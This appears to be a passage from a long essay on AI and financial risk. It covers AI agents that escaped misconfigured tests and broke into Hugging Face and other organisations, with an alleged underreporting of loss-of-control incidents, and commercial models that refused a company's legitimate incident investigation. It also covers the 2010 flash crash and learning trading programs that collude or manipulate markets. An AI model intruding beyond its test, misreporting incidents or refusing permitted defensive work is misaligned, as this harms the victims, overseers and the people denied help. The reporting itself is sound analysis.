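Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's agents, have strayed from tests. The company disclosed in July 2026 that they had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The frequency of such episodes is disputed. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The state claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but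 had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

### A practice network with nobody guarding it

Incidents show that AI agents can break into company networks, but not how often they succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a success rate on a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. The model did so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

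The test measures whether a model can complete a long chain of actions, which earlier agents often failed to do. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Success is therefore better evidence that a model could break into small, poorly guarded companies than well-defended ones.

A rate of three in ten also means something different for a program than for a hired burglar. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

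1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

An attacker with an AI agent needs little more than computing time to make five attempts. But attempts against a real company are unlikely to be independent, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders and five copies of one model are likely to get stuck in the same place. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

### Defenders with the same tools

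Hugging Face also used AI to detect and investigate the intrusion. An LLM that sorts its security alerts helped flag it, and LLM agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, which the company says would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because it involved submitting real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from intruders. The attacking agents ran without such safeguards during those few days. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It said that this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other companies to have a model of their own vetted and ready before an attack.

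According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), defenders will need time to find and build the right tools. In July, defenders lacked more than tools. OpenAI's monitoring worked on 27 June, but a person decided to let the run continue. The main intrusion at Hugging Face took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. If agents can get from one server to administrator access in under 13 hours, waiting until Monday morning to respond is too slow, even with good software.

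The harm at Hugging Face remained modest. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero in November 2026. As Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out, this is a personal opinion, not a measured rate. The break-in is only weak evidence about that probability, because the agents were looking for information about a test and had no reason to destroy anything. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Engineers can do all of this from a keyboard, whereas damage to a machine or a warehouse of food is harder to reverse.

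## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: a market moved by programs

The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained information that nobody could use as money. Programs can do more in a financial market, because other traders act on prices and orders as soon as they change. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, with no news to explain it. This flash crash briefly removed nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). The programs involved followed fixed rules, and no one had broken into any computer system.

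### How an order book works

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A limit order states the worst price its owner will accept, and if nobody will trade at that price it waits in the book until somebody does or the owner cancels it. A market order states no price and trades immediately against the best orders waiting. Here is a small book for an imaginary share:

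| Price | Shares buyers are waiting to buy | Shares sellers are waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $10.02 | | 400 |
| $10.01 | | 300 |
| $10.00 | 200 | |
| $9.99 | 300 | |
| $9.95 | 500 | |
| $9.80 | 1,000 | |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | |

Suppose somebody sends a market order to sell 1,200 shares. The first 200 sell at $10.00, the next 300 at $9.99, the next 500 at $9.95 and the last 200 at $9.80. The seller receives $11,932, about 0.6 per cent less than if every share had sold at $10.00, but the latest price is now 2 per cent lower. The price fell because the order used up the buyers offering the most, even though nobody had learned anything bad about the company.

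Now suppose that the buyer at $9.80 cancels just before the sale. The last 200 shares then sell for one cent each. The order at one cent is a placeholder called a stub quote, which trading firms used when they had to show a price but did not want to trade. The depth of a book, meaning how many shares are on order and how close those orders are to the current price, therefore matters as much as the size of a sale.

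In automated trading, programs send, change and cancel these orders. The flash crash began on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, whose data feed showed the quantities of orders waiting within ten price steps of the latest trade, but not who had placed the orders. A program could read that feed and respond with orders of its own. This made the market a software environment much like Rodney's UNIX network, except that every command affected other people's money. Some of the fastest programs belonged to high-frequency traders, firms that buy and sell many times a minute and try to hold very little at any time.

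### Thirty-six minutes

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that pays out according to the level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline at length. Times below are in New York time.

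Buy orders for E-mini contracts had been thinning out all day. Orders for about 100,000 contracts were waiting in the book at the start of trading, and fewer than 50,000 remained by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's speech on the staff's investigation. Berman noted that the depth close to the current price stayed steady until late in the afternoon, so traders watching only that part of the book would have noticed little.

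At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. It used a program that was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using people as well as programs that took price and time into account.

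High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and ordinary buyers absorbed the first sales. Other firms bought the E-mini after its price fell and sold the matching shares, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market. By 2:40, buy orders for only about 15,000 contracts remained in the E-mini book.

The high-frequency traders then began to sell what they had just bought, largely to one another, which the joint report compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading in those 14 seconds, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

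This passing back and forth affected the fund's program because its rule treated volume as demand. If ten firms pass the same 1,000 contracts along a chain of ten trades, volume rises by 10,000 contracts, and a 9 per cent rule calls for selling 900 more in the next minute, even though the number of people who want to own the contracts has not changed.

At 2:45:28 buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32. The exchange's computers then halted trading for five seconds. The pause was meant to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a chosen level. Each sale may push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction.

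Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Berman said that the fund's program sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, while the price was recovering, which suggests that the size of the order mattered less than whether buyers were present.

Shares of individual companies reached their lowest prices after the E-mini had begun to recover. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later, then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Berman calculated that about $25 million would have bought the shares on offer at the 23 per cent discount. Trading firms told SEC staff that they had reduced or stopped trading because they had hit their own risk limits or were waiting to find out whether the prices on their screens were real.

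Some sell orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder prices far below the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. By 3:08 most prices had returned to near their earlier levels.

### Whether fast traders caused it

Many investors and commentators blamed high-frequency trading. Kirilenko and colleagues tested that belief with records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account behind each one. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed those that bought and sold steadily while holding little as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 did about 34 per cent of the trading on the three earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

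The intermediaries could not have absorbed the fund's order to sell 75,000 contracts. The high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Kirilenko and colleagues also compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. During the fall, this pattern differed significantly from that of the earlier days for the market makers, but not for the high-frequency traders.

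High-frequency traders' ordinary behaviour can still make a fall worse. Over the three calm days, they did about 34 per cent of the selling that used up waiting orders at the best price, but 55 per cent of the last 100 such sales before the price dropped a step. They were taking the last good prices before others could. This habit moves a price slightly sooner on a calm day, but it speeds the fall when a large seller is pushing the price down. In an earlier version of the paper, first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" in this way.

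The evidence supports this distinction reasonably well. The same firms traded the same way on days without a crash, so their habits alone cannot explain why it came that afternoon, though they help explain why a large sale turned into a collapse. Berman described a similar pattern in shares, where 17 high-frequency firms did 40 to 50 per cent of the trading by value and "did ride that wave down". But the joint report drew on an early draft of the economists' paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The economists' data also covered only completed trades, not cancelled orders.

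Normally, when the E-mini is cheaper than the shares behind it, traders buy the E-mini and sell the shares until the gap closes. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this trade broke down, which would have left the fund selling to the few buyers in a single market.

### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader from Hounslow in west London, with manipulating the E-mini and helping to cause the crash (Fortune, 2015). They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misread supply or demand. For example, a spoofer might place large sell orders so that other traders expect the price to fall and sell first. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price.

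Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted to making at least $12.8 million from the scheme over about five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a press release about the parallel civil case, describes his program's orders on 6 May. They were worth $170 million to more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all the sell orders in the book. The program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

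The court order states that Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, not that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, considered it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause and supported the joint report's explanation. The timing supports their view, since Sarao's program cancelled its large orders at 2:40, before the buy side of the book shrank from about 15,000 contracts to about 1,000. He also manipulated the price on at least eleven other days without a comparable crash.

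Spoofing could still have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon, and the order book was unusually thin when the fund began to sell. Sarao's guilty plea establishes what he did, but it is poor evidence of how the market would have behaved without him, because the charges carried a combined maximum of 380 years in prison and he had little reason to dispute his effect on the market. He spent four months in jail and, in January 2020, received a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

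Both explanations give a program a central role, but people chose the fund's rule, and a person set Sarao's program to deceive. The crash is therefore evidence of how much a program's orders can move a market, but not about whether an AI would choose effective orders, or about trading programs that learn to manipulate without instructions.

### Knight Capital and the Associated Press

Two later episodes were smaller and had clearer causes. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, began using new software that split customers' orders into small pieces. A technician had failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. The new instructions accidentally switched on a disused function on that server. The function kept sending orders because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled.

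According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the server made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue from outside investors within days. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

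Knight's loss was mostly other traders' gain, since the firm kept buying at high prices and selling at low ones. No attacker was involved, but the episode suggests what an intruder inside a trading firm could do. The intruder would not need its own money or account, because it could use the firm's.

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The hackers sent no orders to any exchange, but traders who believed the post sold. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1 per cent, which briefly took about $136 billion off the value of its companies, and recovered within about five minutes as the agency and the White House denied the story. Some of the selling probably came from programs that read headlines, but nobody has established how much. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's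 magazine, counts the episode as a flash crash, like that of 2010.

### What confined the losses

The five-second pause in E-mini trading already existed in 2010 and probably did more than anything else to end the fall. The exchanges also had a procedure for cancelling clearly mistaken trades, and that evening they agreed to cancel those made at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. An investor whose stop order had sold a share at half that price therefore got nothing back. A halt of the whole stock market required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and the market did not fall that far.

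Regulators added several controls afterwards. From June 2010 exchanges paused trading in a large company's share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Berman explained that a common pause was better than each firm pausing on its own, which he compared to a stadium where many people cannot see the field because half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. Limit-up/limit-down replaced these pauses from 2013. It blocks trades outside a price band that moves with recent prices, and pauses trading in the share if its price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC also banned stub quotes in late 2010 and later lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to 7 per cent.

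Of the safeguards added after the crash, the most important against a program trying to do harm was the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to check each order for obvious errors and against credit and capital limits before the order reaches an exchange. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders under the broker's name without these checks. The rule was in force when Knight's server malfunctioned, but a digital safeguard works only if an institution runs it, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule.

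These rules act as fast as the trading does, which human supervisors could not. Regulators needed nearly five months to explain 36 minutes of trading, and almost five years to charge Sarao. Prices also recover because a company still has its factories and customers after its share price collapses, so buyers return once they trust what they see. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues judged that such events shake confidence for a while but probably have little effect on markets' ability to direct money and risk. That judgement concerns crashes that ended within the hour, so it is less reassuring about false information that takes weeks to disprove.

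Other traders could not see who was behind Sarao's orders, but the exchange's records showed which account they came from. To trade directly, a program needs not only an internet connection but also an account with a broker, money to back its orders, and a person or company that has passed identity checks. An AI system acting alone would have to be given these things, persuade somebody to lend them, or steal them. Trading firms routinely give them to their programs, so the requirement restrains outsiders far more than it restrains an AI already at work inside a bank.

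The Associated Press hackers needed none of this to move prices, though they would have needed a trading account to profit from the fall. Someone who wants only to disrupt the market doesn't need to profit, but the disruption lasts only while people believe the message.

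## Trading programs that learn to collude or manipulate

The programs in the 2010 crash followed rules that people had written, and Sarao's program deceived other traders because he wanted it to. A program that learns develops its own rules by trying orders and repeating the profitable ones. If a harmful strategy is the most profitable, the program may settle on it even though nobody asked for it. Economists have tested this in simulated markets, where they know exactly what each program was rewarded for.

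*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, traces the question of whether programs can learn to collude to research on shop prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that competing pricing programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs exchanged no messages, but they punished any program that undercut the others. Economists call this tacit collusion.

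### Two traders who know too much

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies the question in financial markets, using a repeated version of Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. In each round, a few speculators learn what an asset is worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons, add random orders. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sets one price from the combined orders. Other investors respond to the price but know nothing about the asset's value.

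When speculators buy on private information, their buying reveals it. Suppose that two speculators know a share is worth $110, everybody else thinks it is worth $100, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares the two buy. The numbers are invented, but Kyle's game has the same trade-off between buying more shares and paying more for each one.

| What the two speculators do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit each |
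|---|---|---|---|
| Compete, each choosing its best order given the other's | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

Both do better if they both hold back, but each does better still by cheating while the other holds back. To get the $12,500, human speculators would normally have to talk to each other.

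Dou and colleagues replaced the humans with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). Each program keeps a table with a score Q(s, x) for every order x it could place in every situation s, where the situation includes the last price. After each round it updates the score of the order it has just placed:

Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) Q(s, x) + α [profit + ρ · (best score available in the next situation)]

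α sets how much one result can change the score, and ρ sets how much later rounds count compared with the current one. The program usually places the order with the highest score and occasionally tries a random one. It is not instructed to cooperate and receives no messages from its rivals.

After enough rounds the programs settled into holding back. Dou and colleagues found that these programs sustained profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". Researchers usually measure such results on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the profit of a perfect cartel. In the shop-pricing experiments of Calvano and colleagues, programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A high score can still mean a small gain. In the table above, the difference between 0 and 1 is $1,389 a round, so perfect collusion between two speculators adds only an eighth to their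 profits.

When the speculators hold back, the price moves halfway from $100 to the true value instead of two thirds of the way, so everyone else learns less about that value from it. Dou and colleagues also found that the market became less liquid, meaning that an ordinary order moved the price more.

### Punishment and shared mistakes

The programs reached this result in two ways, depending on how noisy the market was.

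When there was little noise, the programs learned to punish cheating. A program can see the price but not its rival's orders. If both hold back, the price should be $105, so a price of $106.25 suggests that one of them has cheated. The program responds by trading aggressively for a while. Cheating gains $1,563 once, but the aggressive trading that follows costs $1,389 in every round it lasts, so a program that gives enough weight to later rounds learns not to cheat.

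Punishing cheaters based on the price stops working if noise traders often buy or sell thousands of shares, because a random order for 1,250 shares also moves the price to $106.25, making the price poor evidence of cheating. It also fails if the market maker already sets prices close to the true value, since little profit is left to protect. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, punishment therefore appears only when prices are not too efficient and speculators' information advantage is not too great.

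With a lot of noise, the programs made the same mistake. Suppose noise traders happen to buy 4,000 shares in one round, which adds $4 to the price. A bold order for 3,750 shares then loses about $940, whereas 2,500 shares would still have made $2,500 if both speculators were holding back. After the loss, the program lowers the bold order's score and switches to other orders, so it rarely finds out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky result corrects itself, because the program repeats the order and its score drifts back towards the average. Bold orders have the most variable results, so they are the likeliest to be dropped this way. Each program's scores end up roughly right for the orders it still places but wrong for those it has abandoned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning.

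In a talk at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) called collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through over-pruning "artificial stupidity". Over-pruning may be the more troublesome of the two for regulators, because it involves no threat to detect and, as the survey notes, persists even in efficient markets. It is also the result most likely to depend on the simple algorithm that Dou and colleagues chose, since a more capable algorithm might avoid it.

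### Programs that plan ahead

Speculators who hold back make prices move too little. In later work, the same economists studied programs that push prices too far.

Basic Q-learning reacts to the current situation, while newer programs plan by anticipating how an order now will change the situation they trade in later. Luohan Academy's abstract *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with three kinds of participant. Positive-feedback investors buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mistaken prices, but with limited means. A few informed speculators can coordinate their trades over time.

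If a share is worth exactly $100 and its price responds to trades as before, speculators who together buy 4,000 shares pay an average of $102 and push the price to $104. Trend-chasers see the rise and buy 3,000 more, which pushes the price to $107. The speculators then sell their 4,000 shares at an average of $105, which brings the price down to $103, and make $12,000. The trend-chasers still hold their shares, which they bought at an average of $105.50.

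A program that looks only at the current round would avoid the first step, because it means paying more than the share is worth. The step makes sense only as preparation for the sale. Timing also matters, because a speculator who sells early pushes the price down for the other. Goldstein reported that the programs learned to build a bubble together by trading aggressively, then unwind it in a coordinated way that looked like a crash. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the strategy as manipulation of the positive-feedback investors.

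The result depends on the economists' assumption that the market contains trend-chasers who never learn and arbitrageurs without enough money to stop a bubble. Real markets have many similar traders, but real trend-chasers can lose their money or change their habits, which would make a strategy that exploits them less profitable.

### One program on its own

A single program can manipulate a market without colluding with others. In a 2020 paper, Takanobu Mizuta, a researcher at an asset-management company, asked whether an AI could manipulate a market "at its own discretion". He used a genetic algorithm, which generates many trading plans, keeps the most profitable, varies them and repeats. The program traded in an artificial market and was rewarded only for profit. It settled on market manipulation as the best plan, although Mizuta had not intended this.

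The artificial market mattered because its other traders responded to the program's orders. A program trained only on recorded prices cannot discover that its own buying raises the price, because those prices don't change in response to its orders. Firms that want realistic training therefore have a reason to use simulations in which a program can learn to manipulate the market.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023), by Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman, describes a program that learned to trade in a simulated market. A benchmark is a published figure, often an average of recent trade prices, that other contracts use to decide who owes what. The program also held an outside position whose value depended on the benchmark, and its reward combined the results of its trades and that position. It learned to trade at a disadvantage to shift the benchmark, because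 the outside position gained more than the trades cost. A human trader used a similar strategy against the crypto platform Mango Markets in 2022.

The program acted only partly unprompted. Nobody told it to move the benchmark, but Shearer and colleagues rewarded it when the benchmark moved. Mizuta's program is a clearer case of unprompted manipulation, since its only reward was trading profit. Even so, a bank that trained a program on its trading desk's total profit, including profit from contracts tied to a benchmark, would come close to recreating Shearer's experiment, perhaps without noticing.

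### Whose intent?

American law generally treats market manipulation as a matter of intent. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, requires scienter, a culpable state of mind. The ban on spoofing in futures markets also depends on intent, because honest traders routinely and lawfully place and cancel orders.

Prosecutors could show what Sarao intended, but a learning program might place and cancel orders in the same way because doing so had earned the highest score. The lawyer Joseph Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, argues that the drafters of Rule 10b-5 had human defendants in mind, and that a culpable state of mind becomes hard to identify when an autonomous system is optimising towards a goal. He later added that securities law often assumes that an identifiable human made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed.

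The gap is narrower than it may sound. American courts accept some forms of recklessness as scienter, so a firm that releases a profit-seeking program without checking for a known danger may give prosecutors grounds for a case. Published experiments like Mizuta's make it harder for firms to plead ignorance. Mizuta suggested requiring builders to prevent their programs from manipulating markets. Regulators in the European Union and Britain can also bring civil cases over trading that gives misleading signals, and they need not prove intent, although criminal cases still generally require proof of a culpable state of mind.

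Collusion raises a similar difficulty, because cartel law is concerned with agreements. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) made this his main objection to Dou and colleagues, asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. He is right about ordinary English and much of the law, but investors get the same worse prices whatever the behavior is called. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that collusion by pricing programs acting without human intervention does not violate the main American cartel statute, and he proposed ways to make it unlawful.

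Investigators can rerun a program, which they cannot do with a human suspect. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes experiments in which researchers force one program to cut its price and observe whether its rival retaliates. Such a test can reveal learned punishment without anyone having to examine the program's internal workings. It would reveal much less about over-pruning, which involves no retaliation.

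### From the simulation to the exchange

Most of the experiments involve only a handful of learning traders, and the number of traders strongly affects how easily cheating can be punished. With ten informed speculators in the earlier example, each would make $2,500 a round if all held back and about $830 if they competed, so there is more to gain from colluding. But a speculator that cheated while the others held back would make more than $7,500, and nobody could tell from the price which one had cheated.

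Newcomers also threaten collusion. If a third speculator with the same information joins the two who hold back at 2,500 shares each, its best order is also 2,500 shares. The price then goes to $107.50, the same as if all three had competed, so the collusion is gone even though the original two have not changed their orders. Collusion survives only if newcomers also learn to hold back, or if few firms can get the information.

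By contrast, *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) models a larger population of traders, each learning separately, and finds that non-competitive pricing can still emerge. "Pseudo-collusion" is an apt term, because traders who learn the same way don't need to watch one another to produce such pricing. Similar mistakes are plausible in practice if many firms build on the same few AI models.

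Training is also slow, taking hundreds of thousands of rounds in the shop-pricing experiments. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, but at one order a second they would take about 21 American trading days. Newer methods need fewer rounds. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* cites a 2026 study by Frick in which programs reached above-competitive prices after much less training than standard Q-learning needs.

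The fact that the simulated market never changes seems a better reason for doubt than the number of rounds. In a real market, news arrives, rivals rewrite their programs and regulators change the rules, so a punishment strategy may be out of date before both sides have learned it.

In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders say they will stay in work for a while because an agent could go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. They have an interest in that answer, but firms' current use of AI supports them. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, published a survey in October 2026 in which 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

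### The Bank of England's change of tone

The Bank of England's view of the present has been close to the traders'. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. In April 2026 the Bank wrote to the Treasury Committee that firms had not adopted the more advanced forms of AI in a way that would present systemic risk.

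In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in Portugal that relying on a human to approve every action was "unlikely to be realistic". She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank is simulating herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, and is considering switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

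In November Hall gave a speech called *Principals and Agents*. By then he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month the committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also listed collusion and manipulation by trading programs among his concerns that month.

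These warnings are forecasts by people whose job is to look for trouble early, and they combine dangers that behave differently. In herding, many programs react alike to the same event and push the price the same way. Herding gets worse as more programs join, while collusion through punishment gets harder. A large, fast price movement triggers a trading halt or kill switch, which can interrupt herding. Speculators who collude by holding back never trigger one, because they make the price move too little.

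There is less evidence from live markets than the warnings might suggest. All the trading experiments described here were simulations. The closest real-world evidence of learned collusion comes from petrol stations in Germany, where Stephanie Assad and colleagues inferred from pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. Assad and colleagues could not examine the software itself, so the pattern is consistent with the software having learned to avoid price competition but does not prove it.

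Exchanges already use learning programs in narrower roles. Nasdaq, for example, has an SEC-approved order type that uses reinforcement learning to adjust how long an order must wait before it can trade. Such a program can affect prices a little, but it cannot start a bubble by buying shares.

If trading programs had learned to collude by trading cautiously on a real exchange, outsiders might not notice. Regulators can see which account placed each order but not the true value of a share, and a cautious order from a colluding program looks like one from a cautious person.

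## Stealing money through software: Bangladesh Bank and smart contracts

When a trading program manipulates a market, the profit goes into an account belonging to the firm that runs it. A thief also has to move the money somewhere the owner and the police cannot reach. The hackers who robbed the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016 relied on people in Manila to do this. Thieves who rob smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, can take and store the money without anyone's help, but they may still need people to spend it.

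### Thirty-five payment orders

Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them by sending instructions through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The hackers got in by email, according to PYMNTS's *Anatomy Of A Bank Heist, SWIFT-ly Done By Phishers*, which draws on a 2018 U.S. criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean.

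By January 2016 the hackers had the login details of two bank officials. On 4 February, a day before the Bangladeshi weekend, they sent the New York Fed 35 payment orders totalling $951 million, according to TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*. The Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million, and flagged the rest as suspicious. Reuters later reported that luck played a part, because the receiving bank branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila and Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. Of the $101 million, $20 million went to Sri Lanka, where a misspelling of "Foundation" in the recipient's name stopped the transfer. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines.

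According to SunStar, Bangladesh Bank's later lawsuit puts the total at 70 orders worth $1.94 billion. Both numbers are about double the usual ones, which could mean the hackers sent the whole batch twice.

The hackers may not have needed anyone in Dhaka to break in, although a senior Bangladeshi investigator told Reuters in December 2016 that some Bangladesh Bank officials had deliberately exposed the bank's systems.

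### Four accounts and the casinos

According to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, four accounts in invented names were opened at the Jupiter Street branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in May 2015 and lay unused until the stolen dollars arrived. Most of the money was then quickly withdrawn and went to Manila casinos and to junket operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos and handle their money.

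Casinos were useful for laundering the money because Philippine anti-money-laundering law did not cover them, Fortune (2016) reported during the Senate hearings on the theft. A gambler can buy chips with stolen money and later cash them in, and an investigator following the bank records cannot trace the money past the casino. Kim Wong, who received some of the money, told senators that a gaming client had brought it in without telling him where it came from. Wong returned $4.6 million and 450 million pesos in cash, and prosecutors cleared him, according to the Inquirer's *WHAT WENT BEFORE*.

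RCBC's staff mattered as much as the casinos. The bank's president at the time blamed "some judgment error from the people on the ground", Fortune reported in 2016. The Philippine anti-money-laundering council filed charges against five RCBC officials and a former treasurer, who it said had "willfully ignored" suspicious activity, according to Business Insurance. In January 2019 a Philippine court convicted the branch's manager, Maia Deguito, of money laundering. In its lawsuit, Bangladesh Bank called RCBC the "bridge" between the New York Fed and the casinos, CFO reported.

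Bangladesh Bank has recovered about $15 million of the $81 million, so the thieves and their helpers kept roughly $66 million, or 7 per cent of the amount the hackers had tried to transfer.

An AI in the hackers' place would have needed the same services. It might have bought some of them by message, and if what Wong said is true, a person can handle millions without knowing whose money it is. Opening four accounts in false names at a bank branch is harder to arrange from a distance, and each additional helper could have refused, stolen the money or talked to the police. Even a saboteur who only wanted Bangladesh to lose its dollars would have needed working accounts to receive them, because banks return payments to accounts that do not exist.

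### Programs that hold money

A blockchain is a ledger of payments. Many computers keep identical copies of it, so no single bank runs it. The ledger records coins at numbered addresses, and anyone who knows an address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the coins there. A program can create an address in a fraction of a second without giving a name.

A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that can hold coins and pay them out according to its own code. To use one, a person or program sends a transaction that names the contract, the function to run and any amounts involved. Every computer on the network then reaches the same result (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*). Exchanges and lenders built from such contracts hold billions of dollars.

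The New York Fed held back thirty suspicious orders in the Bangladesh Bank theft, but no clerk reviews the payments a smart contract makes, so an error in its code can send money to the wrong person. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, an exchange built from smart contracts, by exploiting the direction in which its code rounded numbers.

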